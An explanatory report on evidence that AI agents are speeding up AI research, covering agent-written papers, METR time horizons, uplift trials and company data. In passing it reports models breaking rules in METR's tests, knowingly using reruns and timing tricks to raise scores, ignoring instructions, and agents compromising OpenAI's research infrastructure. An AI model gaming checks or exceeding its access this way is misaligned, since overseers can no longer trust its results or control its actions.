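Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent without using an automatic score. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so it could not find the answers online. The agent, built on Opus 4.8, worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

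The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave the papers overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Originality was not the worst of it, with marks of 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. What they did with those directions was poor, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring faults:

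1. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable. They tested promising hypotheses on small handmade or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as important findings.
2. They responded to criticism without imagination. When an AI reviewer found a flaw in the design, they added a caveat to the paper and kept the design.
3. They did not recover from dead ends. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again.
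4. They used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the $3,000 and stopped hours before the deadline, with papers that failed their own standard.
5. They drifted from their instructions, ignoring rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

The software around a model can also cause such failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Nearly all of the faults reappeared.

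The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Blind review would hide the AI authorship, and AI-written papers have sometimes passed it. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise the one that gets in, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. The detailed reviews by people who knew the question are therefore better evidence, despite the possible bias.

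### What AI has contributed inside the companies

AI has nevertheless improved the way companies build real models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an automatic test that scores each version. Google's Gemini models generate changes, and the best-scoring versions become the starting point for further changes.

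Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. That part of the code ran 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The multiplication must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

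More recent systems do similar work. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented TTT-Discover, which wrote chip code for part of the protein model AlphaFold. Its code beat the best human version by more than 15 percent. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

These are useful gains in code that experts had already worked on. They make the same training cheaper, so a company can spend the savings on a larger model or more experiments. Unlike Dr. GRPO or SDPO, they don't change what a model learns from a given example. People also chose the problem and wrote the test, so AlphaEvolve's success is evidence mainly about the building and running steps rather than the choice of questions.

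OpenAI's example from July 2026 involved an entire model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, staff gave Sol a short prompt that left many details open. Sol chose the training settings, selected the chips and ran the script that trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, after pretraining. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI claimed this saved several weeks of researchers' time, but did not mention the episode in the 81-page safety report on the models.

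Choosing settings and running a script takes skill, and a mistake could have wasted a great deal of computation. But The Decoder's account describes no new training method, so Luna is an example of AI helping to build a model with existing methods. How much Sol contributed depends on how much of the script and data people had already prepared. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of self-improvement, Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, the previous model.

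The companies don't claim more than this in their own safety assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is comparable to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google's assessment of a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, also lists its two thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. The companies are judging their own products, though, and a model below these thresholds can still save researchers a lot of work.

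### How long a task an agent can complete

Individual tests like these go out of date within months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress over a longer period by estimating each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, which may be much longer than the agent takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the estimate works. METR first measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* the length of a task, such a curve has the form

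chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, whatever the value of β. If β is 1, the model reaches an 80 percent success rate only on tasks a quarter as long. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then be 80 percent reliable on tasks of just under seven hours.

According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the length of task that AI models can complete rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. Progress has been faster than people who follow it closely forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that guess already looked too low, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*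 (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the collection METR (2026) introduced that January would take a person eight hours or more.

Cheating makes the numbers still less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model broke the rules. According to R&D World, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, but it did conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

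METR published a new, harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold a year. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

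With the harder tasks, most of the human times are now estimates, because few people can spend a week or more on a test problem. METR (2026) also noted earlier that its tasks were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A model with a very long horizon on such tasks might therefore still be unable to do a researcher's job for the same length of time.

METR therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. This is close to real AI research, since a good test has to measure something that matters, be hard to cheat on and still show differences between models as they improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs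 useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models' judgement is improving too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests. A year earlier, METR had rated every model clearly below the bar. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a curve, so it can't say whether judgement is improving as fast as coding.

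Data from companies' everyday work also suggest that the time horizons overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours.

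Those ratios compare different tasks with different definitions of success, and a real assignment may fail because the person who gave it left out something important, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the difference is probably real, because OpenAI reports that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

### Whether self-correction carries over to research

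An agent that revises a research project can fix a mistake or spoil something that was right, just as a model can when it revises an answer. Fable 5.1 began building SDPO, a method that works, but dropped it after poor early results. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made the opposite mistake and kept working on approaches that had failed. A researcher has to judge which poor results mean that a method doesn't work, and a few experiments often aren't enough to tell.

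The agents corrected themselves best in the nanoGPT contest, where they could test a change with a training run and learn fairly soon whether it had helped. Kimi K3 worked out new coefficients for one of the optimiser's calculations that were, in theory, much more accurate than the old ones. Training with them gave a slightly worse loss, so it dropped the idea that greater accuracy would help. After other parts of the program had changed, Opus 5 revisited a setting it had already tuned and beat its own best result.

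The agents did correct themselves, but they relied on experimental results to find out whether they were wrong. Models that revise their answers also do better with such outside feedback.

Written feedback worked less well. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to have other AI systems review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents had a fair description of what was wrong, but they couldn't use it to produce a better study. A reviewer that rejects every draft also does little to help an agent tell whether the latest one is better.

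In Epoch's test and on CIFAR-10, the models did not correct problems even when they recognised them. Their output indicates that they recognised that the reruns and timing tricks made nothing better, but used them anyway to raise the score. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks may encourage this, since it rewards whatever passes. Better reasoning won't fix it if the model uses that reasoning to find more ways around the test. People then have to check the agent's work, which takes up some of the time it saves.

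The agents may lack good ways to test new ideas more than they lack the ability to have them. Models have recently produced original mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm even a very strange argument. In AI research, an unusual method often performs badly until someone adjusts the rest of the setup to suit it, so an agent that follows the score will tend to make small changes to methods that already work. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of novelty came from the contest or from a limit of the models. A test with larger models, longer deadlines and rewards for useful failures might help separate the two.

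The third claim in the inference, that AI can find better training methods, is so far well supported for tuning and for recombining known techniques, mostly on small models with automatic scoring. None of these tests produced an invention comparable to Muon or SDPO. AI can still do a large part of research, because human researchers also spend much of their time tuning, recombining known techniques and repairing code. An agent that takes over the repairs can shorten a project even if a person still has to choose the question and judge the answer.

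## How much time AI saves AI researchers

A researcher who repairs a training script with an agent's help can record that the repair took six hours. But how much time the agent saved also depends on how long she would have needed alone, which she never finds out. She can guess, or compare the repair with last year's, which may have been easier. A randomised trial is more reliable because it randomly assigns which tasks people do with AI, so the tasks done with and without AI should be alike on average in every other way.

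The result also depends on which tasks the comparison covers. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 32 hours a week on experiments and eight hours writing one analysis script. With AI, a script takes her one hour. Her old week's work would now take 33 hours, so she is 1.2 times as fast. But she uses the eight hours to write eight scripts. Without AI, this new week would have taken 96 hours, which makes her 2.4 times as fast. She didn't write the other seven scripts before because they weren't worth eight hours each, so the value of her work has probably risen less than 2.4-fold.

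Estimates of uplift based on records of people's work with AI have this problem, because the records include the new tasks. METR's *Notes* list one such study, of 5,305 sessions in which METR's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study was meant only to find an upper limit on the productivity gain.

### METR's trials with software developers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

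The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, and one trial could not settle the size of the effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that repeated trials could find anything from a 55 percent cut in working time to a near tripling of it, if the effect varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because many later estimates of uplift rely on people's impressions.

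METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18 percent cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no speed-up. METR still thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

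Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

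A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few of the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine and a half with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20 percent. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is 5 percent.

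Other problems made the task times hard to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some produced work of a different quality with AI, such as code with more tests. One finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speed-up from recent models, but the full results call the data only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is.

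### Comparing two AI models

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which everyone had the same task of speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work.

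The people with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match what the people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4). Because everyone had the same task, nobody could keep the work best suited to AI out of the trial.

The figure compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases, but it suggests that estimates of uplift from early 2026 were too low for this kind of work by the end of the year.

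Making a script run faster is also an unusually favourable task for AI. Anyone can time the script after each change, and models did well at this kind of work in the contests with a fixed score. Fable 5 might save much less time on a project where nobody can quickly tell whether a change has helped. Even on this script, the ratio could differ for a higher or lower target, since the first improvements are often the easiest to find. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research.

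The pilot also measured hours of active human work, which can fall without a project finishing sooner. If a researcher spends four hours instead of eight on a script and then waits a week for a training run, she has halved her working time but hardly changed the finishing date. She can spend the other four hours on a second project, which makes her more productive even though neither project finishes much sooner.

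### More projects, but no more papers

Another trial followed research through to finished papers, though in social science rather than AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

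Papers may follow later, since six months is a short time to start and finish a study. The difference in AI use was also small, because the control group could use AI too. For example, 42 percent of the researchers with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group. If only some of the 400 changed how they worked, the effect on those people could be much larger than 14 percent.

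Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents. They produced more research than people who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher in quality. These differences may have arisen because productive researchers adopt new tools earlier. Given the results from the randomised groups, they aren't strong evidence that the agents increased output.

AI researchers write more code than most social scientists and can often test an idea by running a program, so agents may help them more. But like social scientists, they still have to turn a quick start into a finished result.

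### Estimates without a control group

Surveys are much easier to run than trials, and they tend to give higher figures. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondents reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The survey also asked about speed, and it defined value as what a person, their team or its leadership would find valuable. METR doubts that the true effect is so large. One reason for doubt is that developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

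*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. A scientist who now does 40 hours' work in 33 is about 1.2 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much AI had increased its researchers' productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Using several standard economic models, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

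That conclusion depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase is fourfold. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI published two detailed reports on its own researchers' use of agents, in September and November 2026. Neither has a control group, but both include measurements that outsiders can't make. OpenAI sorted the November figures into inputs, process and outputs, and counted code and experiments as outputs. For judging research acceleration, code and experiments are better treated as activity, since a researcher can produce a lot of both without finding anything useful.

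| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Agent-workdays (eight hours of running time) for each researcher's workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Success on tasks of two to four human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Success on tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

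The success rates count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

#### Inputs: spending and running time

The first two rows measure how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. The median rose fourfold between mid-August and October, which fits the growth rate Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Use is very uneven. In August, the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 worth a day, and by November the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These figures are based on the prices customers would pay, not OpenAI's own costs.

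News reports sometimes mistook these inputs for results. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents produced more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent-workdays of effort, which is running time. An agent that runs for eight hours adds one agent-workday, whether it solves a problem or pursues a hopeless idea.

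The same caution applies to the amount of text that models write. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. OpenAI's legal staff probably don't do 13 times as much legal work as before, so the increase in researchers' tokens isn't a reliable measure of how much more research they do.

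#### Activity: code, experiments and requests for help

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, because they can write the code for an experiment and watch it run. But OpenAI's supply of computation also grew a lot in that time, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without agents. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare researchers who had the same computation but different access to agents.

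A fall in requests for help is more direct evidence of time saved. Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. When an agent fixes a broken experiment, it saves time for both the person who would have asked for help and the colleague who would have given it.

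#### Results: success on researchers' tasks

Success rates are a better measure of the value of the agents' work than running time. Between March and October, the agents' success rate doubled on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours. An agent may take only minutes to do a two-hour task.

A rise in an agent's success rate doesn't cut a researcher's time by the same proportion. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, she does the whole task herself. At a 23 percent success rate, she spends on average 0.75 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.06 hours per task, slightly more than without the agent. At 46 percent, she spends 2.37 hours, which makes her 1.3 times as fast as she would be without it. She may save more time if failed attempts leave her something to build on, or if she can do other work while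 the agent runs.

Success also varies with the type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. With the same invented times, agents would make a researcher 2.2 times as fast at the checks and save her no time on inference code.

The average can therefore rise because people learn what to delegate. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were checks on training runs and the rest were inference code, the average success rate would be 36 percent. If researchers raised the share of checks to three-fifths, it would rise to 57 percent without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so some of the reported improvement may come from better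 choices about what to delegate. Those choices still benefit the company, but they aren't evidence of a better model.

Automated grading adds more uncertainty. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded and estimate how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to judge, leaving out those tasks makes them look better than they are. Automated checks also miss faults that matter to people. METR found that maintainers of a set of open-source projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests.

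People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before the September report. OpenAI said in the same report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its October figures, agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true, since an intern may ask for help, but the time people spend helping reduces the time AI saves.

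#### What the researchers think

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff, and the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But nobody had to make the trade, and people may misjudge the effect of AI on their teams just as they do on their own work. A smaller team would also have more chips per person, which could partly make up for the lost colleagues.

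In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" (large amounts of poor AI-written work). When OpenAI asked them about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. If that is right, agents inside the company have begun to contribute to training methods, which they rarely did in outside tests. It is unclear how much they contributed, because the evidence comes from researchers' memories and "helped" could mean anything from suggesting the idea to running the experiment that confirmed it.

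### Why faster tasks don't make equally fast projects

Even if we measured AI's speed-up on one task perfectly, we would not know its speed-up on a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 go on work that AI makes five times as fast. Those 60 hours become 12, but the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 52 hours. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up on the whole project is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/5), or about 1.9.

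| Change to the project | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours of work goes five times as fast | 52 | 1.9 |
| The same, with ten extra hours to check AI's work | 62 | 1.6 |
| The 60 hours of work becomes instantaneous | 40 | 2.5 |
| The 60 hours goes five times as fast, and the other 40 twice as fast | 32 | 3.1 |

After the first change, the work that AI hasn't sped up takes 40 of the remaining 52 hours, or 77 percent. A modest improvement in that slow work then saves more time than making the fast work even faster. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time.

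The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the work Claude led took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, the speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Time spent supervising Claude would lower this number, and AI's help with the other 74 percent would raise it.

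Amdahl's law also assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. Researchers can change the mix, for example by testing five quick variants of an idea instead of arguing about which one to build. If the extra tests are worth running, this raises the value of their work by more than Amdahl's law predicts.

### Where the remaining time goes

Researchers spend some of the remaining time waiting. A training run that takes ten days still takes ten days even if an agent wrote the code in an hour. A researcher can start other experiments in the meantime, but only if chips are free, and colleagues who also have agents will want the same chips. OpenAI says computing power already limits its progress and may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

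Agents can also cause delays. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. A measure of uplift on individual tasks leaves out such delays, even though they result from using agents.

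Deciding which question to pursue and when to give up on it also takes time, and agents did little of this work at OpenAI. In August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced there. Faster coding can help indirectly, because a quick experiment may settle a question that researchers would otherwise debate, but it doesn't make up for choosing a useless project.

Checking may take more time as agents produce more. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists had growing backlogs of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output. This can happen even with a very capable model. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day.

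AI can do some of the checking, and test programs can do some almost instantly. But an agent that misunderstands the purpose of an experiment may write both the wrong code and a test that the code passes. A person then has to understand the work well enough to notice the mistake, which can take nearly as long as doing the work.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little data on how often AI's errors escape human review. It recommends that companies record how researchers spend their time and look back at how well their reviews caught mistakes. A company that records only the time could look faster because its researchers had stopped checking AI's work.

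## Whether AI progress has sped up, and why

AI can save a company's researchers a lot of time without helping them build better models any sooner. The rate at which models improve is more direct evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research. If models are now improving faster, AI's help is only one possible cause. The company may also have bought more chips, hired more researchers or had a good idea.

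### How to measure a change of pace

No single test can track progress over several years, because a test that was hard in 2023 is trivial for the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

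1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as the tests have enough other models in common. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

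The size of a step on this scale depends on the formula. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right 50 percent of the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent, and another raises it to 88 percent. These steps are equal under this formula, but a different formula could fit the same results and make them unequal. A trend that is straight on one scale would then curve on the other.

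Time horizons have a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in 2024. Some of that rapid growth may result from measuring progress by task length, but the later growth from 40 minutes to many hours can't be explained this way.

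Even on a good scale, a single jump can look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, 105, 110, 125, 130 and 135 in successive half-years. The score rises by 5 points each time, except for one jump of 15. If an analyst starts a new line at 110 and fits it to the last three scores, the line rises 9.3 points per half-year, which makes the pace seem to have nearly doubled. That line predicts a next score of about 147, while a one-time jump followed by the old pace predicts 140. Scores from later models are needed to tell which is right.

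### Faster progress since the first reasoning models

Epoch AI's analysis, published in April 2026, compared eight possible shapes for the trend, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit past scores well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged each shape by its forecasts. It fitted each one to the scores up to a certain date, forecast the next six months of scores, and compared the forecast with the actual results. It then added the next model and repeated the process.

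Progress sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, and the mathematics index. The best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen gradually also forecast well, so the exact size of the speed-up is uncertain. Companies may also now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, but Epoch's broad conclusions held when it adjusted for this.

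The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models came out, so it could have missed a change.

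The three measures on which progress sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards caused the speed-up. So models may not be improving any faster at work that is hard to check, including much of AI research.

### A speed-up that people invented

Reasoning models can speed up AI progress without doing any AI research. People devised the training method, and companies then had plenty of room to scale it up.

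A comparison of GPT-4o with o3, a successor to o1, shows how much this kind of training can add. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had an ECI score of 127 and o3 had 149. That 22-point gap is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can't reflect such a gain because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

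Other developers' models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (35 to 75 percent) therefore came from something other than better pretraining, such as more reinforcement learning or test-time compute.

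AI agents in 2024 were also too weak to have caused the first speed-up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later posts) that nobody at the time attributed it to help from AI. So progress did speed up when o1 arrived, as its early enthusiasts expected, but because people had found a better way to train models.

If reinforcement learning caused the speedup, progress may slow again once companies can no longer increase the share of their computation they use for it. *METR Time Horizons*, written when time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. But in November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. Either companies could still increase reinforcement learning's share, or something else was keeping growth fast.

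### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether AI's help is now a major cause of faster AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed the company's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

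Anthropic gave METR far more access than outside researchers usually get. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

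METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

#### The estimate

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to compare Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

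The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also assumes that METR was right about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, progress would barely have sped up, so the AECI scores alone can't establish a large speed-up.

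When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

Most of METR's team still judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That judgement also relied on evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said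 it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

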